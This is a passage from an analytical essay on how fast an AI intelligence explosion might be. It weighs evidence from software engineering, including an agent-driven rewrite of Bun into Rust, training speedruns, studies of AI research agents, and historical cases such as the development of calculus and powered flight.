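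### Do people who build software expect a slower takeoff?

If large programs are as hard to change as Brooks and Lehman thought, people who have worked on them might be more sceptical of a fast takeoff. Tomasik tested this informally with a chart on his website, Reducing Suffering (2014), which plots the views of about two dozen people against a rough estimate of the years each had worked on commercial software. Those with long careers mostly expected a slow or "soft" takeoff. Matt Mahoney, with 30 years in software, thought there was no shortcut through recursive self-improvement, and Dean Horak, with 37, expected AI to arrive gradually and merge with human life. Among those with little commercial experience, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had sold a word processor and a game while at school, suggested that a takeoff might last "hours or seconds". Yudkowsky had worked on commercial software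 for about two years, and Bostrom apparently not at all.

There were exceptions on both sides. Bill Gates largely agreed with Bostrom despite having decades of experience, and Paul Christiano thought a sudden jump very unlikely while he was still a graduate student. Loosemore had spent 32 years writing software and expected a rapid explosion, although he asked Tomasik in 2019 to move him closer to Goertzel, who thought it would take a few years.

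Tomasik put the chart together in a few hours and described it as not particularly trustworthy. He chose people whose views he happened to know, not a random sample, and had to guess some of their positions. He based his guess about Elon Musk, for example, on Musk's short timelines and alarm about what would follow. He also doubted that experience beyond the first few years adds much insight into the question, and thought that academic programming might be just as relevant. Yampolskiy suggested to him that experience could even mislead, because when Yampolskiy asked Uber drivers about self-driving cars, they were either unworried or didn't know what he was talking about.

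Age is another possible explanation. Tomasik noticed that the believers in a hard takeoff were generally younger, and younger people have had less time to gain work experience. The believers also tended to belong to the same few organisations, so their views weren't independent. He cited a survey in which AI experts gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and 75% within 30 years. The chart is at best weak evidence that experience with software makes people sceptical, and all of that experience came before AI systems could do much programming.

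### Half a million lines in eleven days

In 2026 a large program changed much faster than that experience would have suggested. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in a language called Zig in April 2021. Five years later he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into another language, Rust. Sumner recounts this history in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

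The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner used 64 instances of Claude, 16 on each of four separate copies of the code, to rewrite all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. He barred them from running slow commands, including Rust's standard build tool, and each change had to pass two fault-finding reviews. Nothing compiled at that point, and Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. The whole port took 11 days. At the thousand lines a day that Chiang assumed, one person would have needed almost a year and a half just to type that many lines.

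Sumner, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, hadn't expected it to work, but he changed his mind within days, when a large share of the tests began to pass. He spent most of the 11 days supervising the agents rather than writing code line by line, watching their output for problems and having Claude adjust the process. The result seems to have worked in ordinary use. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

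Several things made this easier than designing a new program. The Zig version already specified what every part should do. The agents could translate many files at once because they kept its structure. Most important, Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked whatever language the program was in. In Lehman's terms, Bun is an E-type program that has to keep changing, but for 11 days it had something close to the fixed specification of an S-type program. Sumner and his colleagues had already dealt with much of the essential complexity over the previous five years.

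The port weakens one of the standard reasons why large programs are hard to change, even though a more intelligent successor to Claude has no older version to copy and no test suite that can confirm every part is right. The choice of programming language is one of the earliest decisions in any project and usually one of the hardest to reverse. If agents can reverse it in under two weeks, an AI developer is much less constrained by its past choices when it wants to move its training code to different chips or replace an old serving system.

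### More code and slightly more software

Bun is a single favourable case, and studies of many programmers find smaller gains. In a 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Demirer and colleagues, also in 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Neither result is close to the tenfold gain that Brooks ruled out. Both studies also count things that vary in size, such as pull requests, which can be a day's work or a corrected spelling mistake.

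The gap between coding and releases is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts. People who build software also have to decide what to make, settle the design, review changes and find out whether users can work with the result. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project and becomes ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before:

new time ÷ old time = 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.64

The project then goes 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, times as fast. If coding became a hundred times faster, the project would go only 1.66 times as fast, and even with instant coding it would go only 1.67 times as fast. Brooks's nine tenths comes from the same calculation, since removing 90% of the work leaves a tenth of the original time.

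Working backwards through the formula from Demirer and colleagues' figures gives a check on the 40% assumption. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity. If one part of a project became 2.8 times as fast and the whole became 1.3 times as fast, that part must originally have taken about 36% of the time. This is only a rough check, because 180% was the largest increase they found and a release isn't a fixed amount of work, but it suggests that the 40% assumption is plausible.

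In a passage that Tomasik quotes, the AI researcher François Chollet made the same point about self-improvement in general, arguing that if one part of a system can improve itself, the other parts will inevitably become bottlenecks. Speeding up the slower work can therefore matter more than speeding up coding further. In the example above, once coding is ten times faster, doubling the speed of everything else would raise the overall speed-up from 1.56 to 2.9. This is a realistic possibility because AI systems already help with design and review, though their help doesn't shorten the wait for a training run.

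Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. When code becomes easy to produce, they may work differently. A team that used to argue for a week about which of five designs was best might build all five and compare them. The project might not finish any sooner, but the result could be better, and a count of releases would not measure that improvement.

The size and age of a program also matter. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. One likely reason for the slowdown is that they had to check and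 correct AI output that didn't follow the high standards and many unwritten rules they knew from working on these mature projects.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and withheld from the study the tasks where they expected it to help most. If so, the real gain was probably larger. The direction of change between the two trials is more informative than either number, and tools have improved again since.

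An AI that repeatedly improved itself would have to keep working on code it had written in earlier rounds. SlopCodeBench, published in 2026, tests this kind of work by giving an agent a program to write and then adding requirements in stages, so that the agent has to extend its own code. In the first results, none of the 11 models completed any problem from start to finish. In most runs, the code became more repetitive and more of its complexity was concentrated in a few functions. This is roughly what Lehman's law of increasing complexity would predict for programmers who never tidy their code. Later models may do better, and a developer could also assign some agents only to tidy the code.

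The Bun port suggests another option when a program becomes too tangled to extend. Agents could rewrite it from scratch in a few days, as long as someone has kept thorough tests of what it has to do. For an AI developer, this would make the tests more valuable than the code. The agents would still have to work out what the tests should require, which Brooks thought was the hardest part of the job.

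## Whether progress in science and AI comes in small steps

An AI developer gains little from being able to rewrite a large program in days without better ideas to put into it. Some people who doubt that an intelligence explosion would be rapid think such ideas come from a long series of small, separate findings. If so, each finding would add only a little, and no single insight could put one AI system far ahead of the rest. The dispute is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

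### Thousands of details or a few deep insights

Robin Hanson has argued for small steps since he and Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he described intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, most of which need many specialised modules. He argued that a system that does well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better system needs thousands of better ones. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen one reasonable architecture (the overall design of a system) do hugely better than another, and he thought getting a lot of detail right mattered more.

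He concluded that one small project could not plausibly improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, and so could not go from weaker than a single person to ruling the world within weeks. This doesn't imply that AI as a whole must advance slowly.

Yudkowsky expected a few deep and very general insights to matter most. Hanson explained in a later post on Overcoming Bias that, for this to happen, small teams that share little would have to produce innovations far larger and more general than usual, perhaps because they draw more on mathematics and basic theory. He saw no sign of this in software, where most of the value comes from many small improvements, and asked for a dataset of software projects that would show that AI is different.

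A reader of that post offered figures from Arimaa, a board game that was long difficult for computers. The program that beat the top human players had gained about 400 Elo points in a year, enough to win about ten out of eleven games against the earlier version. No single change produced most of the gain. The two largest added about 80 points each, together about 40% of the total, while a few others added 25 to 35 each and many added less.

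In 2019 Hanson used citations as a rough measure of how much each research paper contributes. After adjusting for each field's average, the distribution is much the same in every field, with most papers getting few citations and a small number getting very many. Computer science fits this pattern, so AI research did not look unusually lumpy. But the pattern is compatible with large advances, since on one standard fit to such data the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations. Also, citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to how much a paper improved anything.

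Yudkowsky's own examples included human evolution and Go. In MIRI's 2017 *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, he pointed, as Hall had, to how much more humans have achieved than chimpanzees despite similar genes. His Go example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program with a simpler design than its predecessor, which taught itself the game in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Hanson read both cases differently. He thought the crucial difference between humans and other primates was that humans could pass on innovations, which let many small ones build up. He also thought Go was a single narrow task, while a generally intelligent system would need a range of abilities more like a nation's.

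Large language models have since weakened Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that need separate improvement, because one design and one training method made the models better at law, chemistry and programming all at once. In *Foom Update*, a later blog post, he accepted that recent systems suggest "a substantial influence of architecture". He added that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. This is a good point against one project pulling ahead, since even a very large insight may reach several companies at about the same time.

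### Why research takes more and more effort

A different argument is that each step becomes harder than the last. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves thought that software with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Because of the brake, they expected that understanding to come slowly, however fast computers became.

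The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts they were criticising, replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that only about half of that concerns the brain, which makes the brain's design smaller than some large commercial programs. He also argued that software was advancing quickly, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

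The genome argument is weak because a short description can be very hard to find, and a genome only works inside a living cell. The planning problem example is better, though people chose it because it was impressive. The strongest reply is that developers later built capable language models without first working out how people think. The complexity brake may still slow efforts to understand those models, but it did not stop developers from building them.

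The economist Benjamin Jones described a similar problem for inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has to spend longer learning it, specialise more narrowly, or both. Narrow specialists then need larger teams to produce an invention. Patent records fit this account, because over time inventors made their first inventions at later ages, worked in bigger teams and became less likely to change fields. In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas at the end of the 20th century than at its beginning.

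Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the overall effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year. By 2014, sustaining that rate took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 18. For the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

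These findings suggest that a fixed number of researchers can't keep up steady exponential progress. Chips did improve exponentially for decades, but only because research effort grew fast enough to make up for falling productivity. An AI company could expand its effort much faster by running more copies of a model, and it wouldn't have to educate each copy, which removes much of the burden that Benjamin Jones described. However, copying doesn't help if productivity fell because researchers had already found the easiest ideas, and the figures for chips and the economy don't separate this cause from the burden of education. The parameter r measures how much extra effort each further doubling of software needs.

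### Whether science advances in a straight line

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet used the history of science to argue against an explosion. He claimed that science already improves itself, since better tools and theories help scientists find more, yet its progress is "measurably linear". He thought physics achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period. One reason he gave for this was that training takes longer and researchers' fields get narrower as knowledge expands.

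In his reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but attributed it mostly to human bureaucracies obstructing their own work. He also blamed the limits of brains, because nobody can copy knowledge into a newborn and so every person has to start learning from the beginning. He pointed to the exponential growth of world output as a counterexample to Chollet's more general claim that self-improving systems show only linear or levelling progress.

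World output refutes the general claim. But Bloom and his co-authors' figures suggest that exponential growth needed a great deal of extra research effort, so world output doesn't show that a fixed group of researchers would keep accelerating. Yudkowsky's remark about bureaucracy is also hard to reconcile with the falling research productivity they found for both computer chips and farm crops, since very different organisations do that research.

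Whether progress looks linear also depends on how it is measured. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades, but someone who counts doublings instead of transistors will see linear progress over the same period. This problem is severe for Chollet's comparison of two halves of a century, because there is no agreed unit for measuring discoveries in physics.

Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold, because the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. Someone can therefore accept that experiments are a bottleneck and still expect very fast progress.

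### How one training program became 31 times faster

AI research tests the small-steps premise more directly than physics does, because engineers can rerun old methods and time them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a set accuracy at predicting web text. Each run uses one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. Contestants publish their code, so each record can build on the one before.

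The first training time in the NanoGPT speedrun, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was down to about 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which lists more than a dozen changes. These include arithmetic with fewer digits, letting each word look back over a shorter stretch of text, and a new optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time to 86 seconds, a 31-fold improvement. If every record had contributed equally, each would have made training about 4.6% faster. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that a newer contest, for models that work with tables of data, also cut training time, from 74 minutes to 55 seconds.

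The steps varied in size. The new optimiser, Muon, alone cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. Most of the gains came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026) divided the total speedup into a factor of 6.7 from ideas that contestants imported, 3.0 from ideas they adapted and 1.6 from ideas they invented.

This is good evidence that many small changes can add up to a large gain, but the contest's rules favour such changes. Contestants can't collect better data or aim for a more capable model. They also started with a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, so the contest could not measure the gain from that design.

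AI agents were poor at repeating these steps in early 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) gave agents each record's code and asked them to match the next record. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With detailed descriptions of the changes, the best agent recovered about 46%. When the best agent had to build on its own code from one record to the next, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. An AI that improves itself would have to avoid this kind of decline.

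Agents a year later did much better. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect left two agents to work for two weeks on a version of the contest. This version allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings, and counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents made about 10,000 runs. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the best human result at the time of 2,990. This 2% improvement is very small even by the contest's standards.

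Prime Intellect later tested 18 models over 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The best, Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while a person claimed to have reached 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the leading models generally found techniques that people already knew rather than fundamentally new methods. METR counted four official records that credited an AI agent alongside a person, and considered the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". METR (2026) also warned that agents may solve such toy problems well but still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier companies use.

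### Two changes that grew with scale

Gains over a longer period look much more uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000.

Researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the newer parts individually reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only a factor of 7.9, because some of the gains overlapped.

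The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The Transformer's advantage depended on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. They also estimated the benefit of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more training text.

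| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| The Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could explain. They concluded that progress looks "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

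The 352 is an extrapolation, though. Their largest models had about 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model of 2023, and a small error in the trend would change the result a lot. Their total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and many small improvements that they didn't count may explain part of that gap. They did not run experiments on training data, and their study leaves out the reasoning models that came after 2023.

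Hanson's experience as a researcher doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. He left AI research in the early 1990s, when computers were so slow that an architecture with advantages at large scale might have looked no better than others. He also claimed in his review that most software innovation happens only once hardware is cheap enough to support it, which fits the Transformer's history well.

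Even a large idea can produce smooth progress if its benefits grow with computing power. Developers adopted the Transformer over a few years, and its advantage over the LSTM then kept growing as training runs got larger. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 study of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that algorithms mostly improved in small increments, which also formed fairly smooth curves over the years. We can't tell from a smooth curve alone whether many small ideas or one large one produced it.

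*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show what this might mean for an explosion. The usual assumption is that capability C is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the computing used for training, T. The extreme alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so capability is 100. If automated researchers suddenly raise A to 100, the usual formula gives 1,000, but this one still gives 100 because there isn't enough computing power to benefit from the better algorithms. The same work also offers a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. If computing power stopped growing, they or their AI systems might look for other kinds of methods.

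### The steps that AI systems can take

AI agents that are good at details could speed up progress a great deal if it comes mostly from small details, but they will help less if it depends on rare new architectures, until they can find those too. The small-steps premise therefore makes current agents look more important to a possible explosion, though critics use it to argue the opposite.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do more than improve a fixed score. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of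 model credit and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well, though. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also similar to the original authors'.

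The agents lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and for how long. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent even half of its credit for the model. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model had similar problems.

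Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. But the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, so bias probably doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledged that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If frontier development consists mostly of improving well-defined scores, the agents' weakness matters less.

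Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that a change that helps at large scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments. An agent that keeps whatever helps in a five-minute trial will therefore tend to collect modest improvements and may discard an advance as important as the Transformer.

In mathematics, AI systems have produced some more surprising steps. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a set of 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult of the hundreds still open. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem, while four other models solved none. Astra reached a total of five in further attempts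 with larger budgets, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the five was a question Erdős posed in 1931 about how tightly one can pack whole numbers if no two groups of them have the same sum. Astra found that tighter packings exist than Erdős had believed possible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. We can't tell from the solved problems alone how many attempts failed, but a low success rate matters less when a company can run thousands of attempts and a computer can check the results.

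The importance of a problem doesn't show how large a step solved it, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Experts need time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea. An earlier AI result on another Erdős problem seems to have contained one. According to Quanta Magazine, it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. People improved the result within weeks, and related techniques soon solved other important problems.

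These successes are compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' findings. Erdős had already asked the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Checking a proof in Lean also takes far fewer resources than testing a new AI architecture.

### Small steps at high speed

Even if Hanson's premise is true of AI, an intelligence explosion could still be fast. Small steps make progress smooth, but its speed depends on their size and frequency. The 77 speedrun records took 22 months. At one record a day, the same 31-fold gain would have taken 11 weeks, without a dramatic gain on any single day.

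Even if progress comes in small steps, one company can get far ahead of its rivals. Suppose one company finds a 4.6% improvement every day while another finds one every week, and neither shares its results. After ten weeks, the first company's software is about 23 times as efficient as at the start and the second's is about 1.6 times as efficient, though neither company has had a great insight. A company could get this far ahead if it had more copies of a capable AI at work, or if its improvements helped it find the next ones sooner.

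Working in parallel has limits. Some findings overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined theirs, and coordinating many workers can waste much of their effort. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online. Copies of an AI could exchange information much faster than those players.

Small steps do imply slow progress when each step depends on the last and takes a long time to test. If 77 improvements each needed a three-month training run, and each run could start only after the previous one had finished, the runs would take more than 19 years. Faster thinking would barely shorten that. Small steps also imply slow progress when they get harder faster than research effort can grow, or when the gains have to wait for new computing hardware.

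Hanson's narrower conclusion, that no single project will get far ahead of the others, needs different conditions. It is most plausible if useful findings depend on data, equipment or customers spread across many organisations, and if those organisations sell or publish what they learn. An isolated project would then lose more by missing other people's discoveries than it gained by keeping its own discoveries secret. An AI company that could do most kinds of research itself would lose much less by isolating itself.

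## What calculus and other historical cases are taken to show

Nobody has yet observed AI systems building a series of better successors without human help, so people who argue about the speed of an intelligence explosion often turn to history. Calculus is a good first case because it was a major conceptual advance, needed almost no equipment, and developed in steps that historians can date.

### How people developed calculus

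Calculus solves two kinds of problem. One is how fast something is changing, which on a graph is the slope of a curve, and the other is how much area lies under a curve. In the third century BC, Archimedes found the area between a parabola and a straight line that cuts across it. He drew a triangle in the space, then smaller triangles in the remaining gaps, and so on. Each round of triangles has a quarter of the total area of the round before, so if the first triangle has an area of 1, the whole space has an area of:

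1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

His proof was rigorous, but it worked only for this curve, and other shapes needed new arguments.

More than 1,800 years later, in 1635, the Italian mathematician Bonaventura Cavalieri published a more general approach. He treated a solid as a stack of infinitely thin slices, so two solids of the same height have the same volume if their slices have equal areas at every level.

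In France, Pierre de Fermat was working on slopes at about the same time. Suppose someone wants to cut a 10-metre rope into two pieces whose lengths give the largest possible product. If one piece is x metres long, the product is x(10 − x). Fermat reasoned that near the highest point of a curve, a tiny change hardly alters the height. He therefore added a tiny amount e to x and treated the two products as equal:

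x(10 − x) = (x + e)(10 − x − e)

This simplifies to e(10 − 2x − e) = 0. Dividing by e leaves 10 − 2x − e = 0, and ignoring the tiny e gives x = 5, which is correct. But Fermat divided by e, which is allowed only if e isn't zero, and then treated e as zero.

Fermat and René Descartes also worked out how to describe curves with equations. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, credits Descartes's geometry with helping lead to calculus by giving mathematicians a systematic way to turn geometry into algebra.

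In 1670 Isaac Barrow, a professor at Cambridge, published a geometrical proof that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse operations. Adding a thin strip to the area under a curve increases it by roughly the height of the curve times the width of the strip. The area therefore grows at a rate equal to the curve's height, so anyone who can work backwards from a rate can find an area. The Scottish mathematician James Gregory had published a similar result two years earlier.

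Isaac Newton had already turned this relationship into a general method in 1665 and 1666, but he published no full account until 1704. Gottfried Leibniz found his own version in Paris in 1675 and published it from 1684, with the notation that people still use. In 1696 the Marquis de l'Hôpital published the first textbook on the part of calculus that deals with slopes. In Leibniz's notation, Archimedes's result takes one line. For the parabola y = 1 − x², between x = −1 and x = 1, the area is:

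∫(1 − x²) dx = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

The triangle inside it has an area of 1, just as in Archimedes's version.

Nobody could yet justify the step in which Fermat's e vanished. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley mocked such terms as "the ghosts of departed quantities". Augustin-Louis Cauchy rebuilt calculus on the idea of a limit in the 1820s, and Karl Weierstrass gave limits their modern definition in lectures in Berlin around 1860. His definition uses only ordinary numbers. A quantity approaches a limit if, for any margin of error, it eventually gets within that margin and stays there.

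### Could an AI have done it faster?

Klainerman, a mathematician who studies black holes, uses calculus to argue against an intelligence explosion. AI systems improve at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word. Training adjusts them to reduce a score called a loss function, and Klainerman asks what loss function would have led to calculus or quantum mechanics. He thinks the great breakthroughs in science came from new frameworks, which nobody reaches by working faster within an old one. He also points out that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking that produced the ideas.

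A partial answer to this challenge is that many steps towards calculus had something like a score, since any new method for finding areas had to give 4/3 for Archimedes's parabola. A program could have searched for methods that passed such tests. The insight that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse operations is harder to explain this way, because nobody had set it as a problem. But nobody gave Newton a loss function for calculus either, and training on one objective can produce abilities that no one specified. Klainerman accepts that optimisation can have unexpected results, though only within a space that people have prescribed. The main question is whether a new framework lies outside that space. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would propose insightful mathematical definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls this forecast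 irresponsible.

Klainerman's argument is mainly about whether AI can make such advances at all. The dates also support two opposite readings about speed. These are reconstructions of how each side could use the case and don't come from a particular author.

On the slow reading, even the ablest people had to wait for others to lay the groundwork. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Newton, but he had no algebra. After Cavalieri, it still took 61 years and several of the best mathematicians in history to produce a calculus textbook, and sound foundations took another century and a half. Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus within ten years of each other, which suggests that the discovery depended more on what mathematicians already knew than on one exceptional mind. Many other discoveries fit this pattern. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries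 and inventions made independently by two or more people. If discoveries mostly arrive when the groundwork is ready, a much cleverer mathematician might have sped up calculus by only a few years.

On the fast reading, most of the delay had little to do with how hard the mathematics was. For much of the time between Archimedes and Cavalieri, hardly anyone was working on these problems. One of Archimedes's explanations of how he found his results was lost until 1906. Seventeenth-century mathematicians exchanged ideas in letters that took days or weeks to arrive, and Newton kept his method largely private for decades. The final step was also quick for people who had caught up. Newton began to study advanced mathematics in 1664 and had a general method by late 1666. Leibniz knew little of the subject when he reached Paris in 1672, and took about three years to develop his own method.

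Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence for a slow intelligence explosion than it first seems. It suggests that a genius can't skip far ahead, but if each step becomes fairly easy once the previous one is complete, an AI that completes each step sooner can also start the next one sooner.

The long wait for rigour is also weak evidence that an intelligence explosion would be slow, because people used calculus successfully in the meantime. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used it to predict when Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun, and were right to within about a month. The missing foundations did cause errors. Cauchy himself published a false theorem about infinite sums in 1821, and Niels Abel pointed out exceptions five years later. AI developers are in a similar position when they improve models they can't fully explain.

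A better argument for slowness is that mathematicians sometimes get their questions from nature. Klainerman cites Henri Poincaré's view that without such questions they would go round in circles. Planetary motion was one of the most important subjects for the new calculus, and Johannes Kepler's laws describing it relied on some 20 years of observations by Tycho Brahe. Mars takes 687 days to orbit the Sun, however fast astronomers work. But someone could have developed much of calculus from problems about areas and slopes alone, so it isn't clear how much time the observations would have added.

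### Eleven days or six years

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the work can be divided. If, say, 50 mathematicians were working towards calculus at any given time during the 61 years from Cavalieri's book to l'Hôpital's, together they would have supplied 3,050 person-years of work.

Ten thousand copies of an AI as able as those mathematicians, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would supply 100,000 person-years of work every year. If the work divided perfectly among them, the 3,050 person-years would take 3,050 ÷ 100,000 of a year, or about 11 days. If every step had to wait for the one before, only the faster thinking would help, and the work would take 61 ÷ 10, or 6.1, years.

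The truth would probably lie between these extremes. Economists call one reason the stepping-on-toes effect. As Ord explains, twice as many researchers working at once are less than twice as productive, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. A standard model says that output grows with the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. In this example there are 200 times as many researchers, each thinking ten times as fast, so:

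time in years = 61 ÷ (10 × 200^λ)

The work takes 11 days if λ is 1 and 6.1 years if λ is 0. If λ is 0.5, meaning that four times as many researchers do twice as much, it takes just over five months. If λ is 0.25, it takes about a year and seven months.

The 6.1-year figure is too high if the mathematicians spent much of the 61 years waiting for letters or working on other things. If calculus took five successive steps of three years' thought each, roughly as long as Leibniz needed for his, it took only 15 years of thinking in total. An AI thinking at ten times human speed would finish in 18 months without extra copies.

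All these estimates assume that the AI is as good at mathematics as Fermat and Newton, which Klainerman doubts. They also leave out experiments, which the mathematicians rarely needed but AI researchers have to run.

### Powered flight

Aircraft required physical experiments as well as ideas. The case for the slow reading is that the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, but nobody made a controlled powered flight for another 104 years. Otto Lilienthal made around 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Even with better theory, people would still have needed light engines and practice in the air.

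Those who favor the fast reading stress how little effort the final stage took. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business, began serious work in 1899 and flew in 1903. Their gliders had performed worse than published data predicted, so in late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes in a couple of months. Each full-size glider had taken them a season to build and fly. AI developers hope to test ideas faster and more cheaply in the same way, by using small models. The comparison works only if small tests predict full-scale results, and the Wrights still had to build and fly a full-size glider in 1902 to find out whether theirs did.

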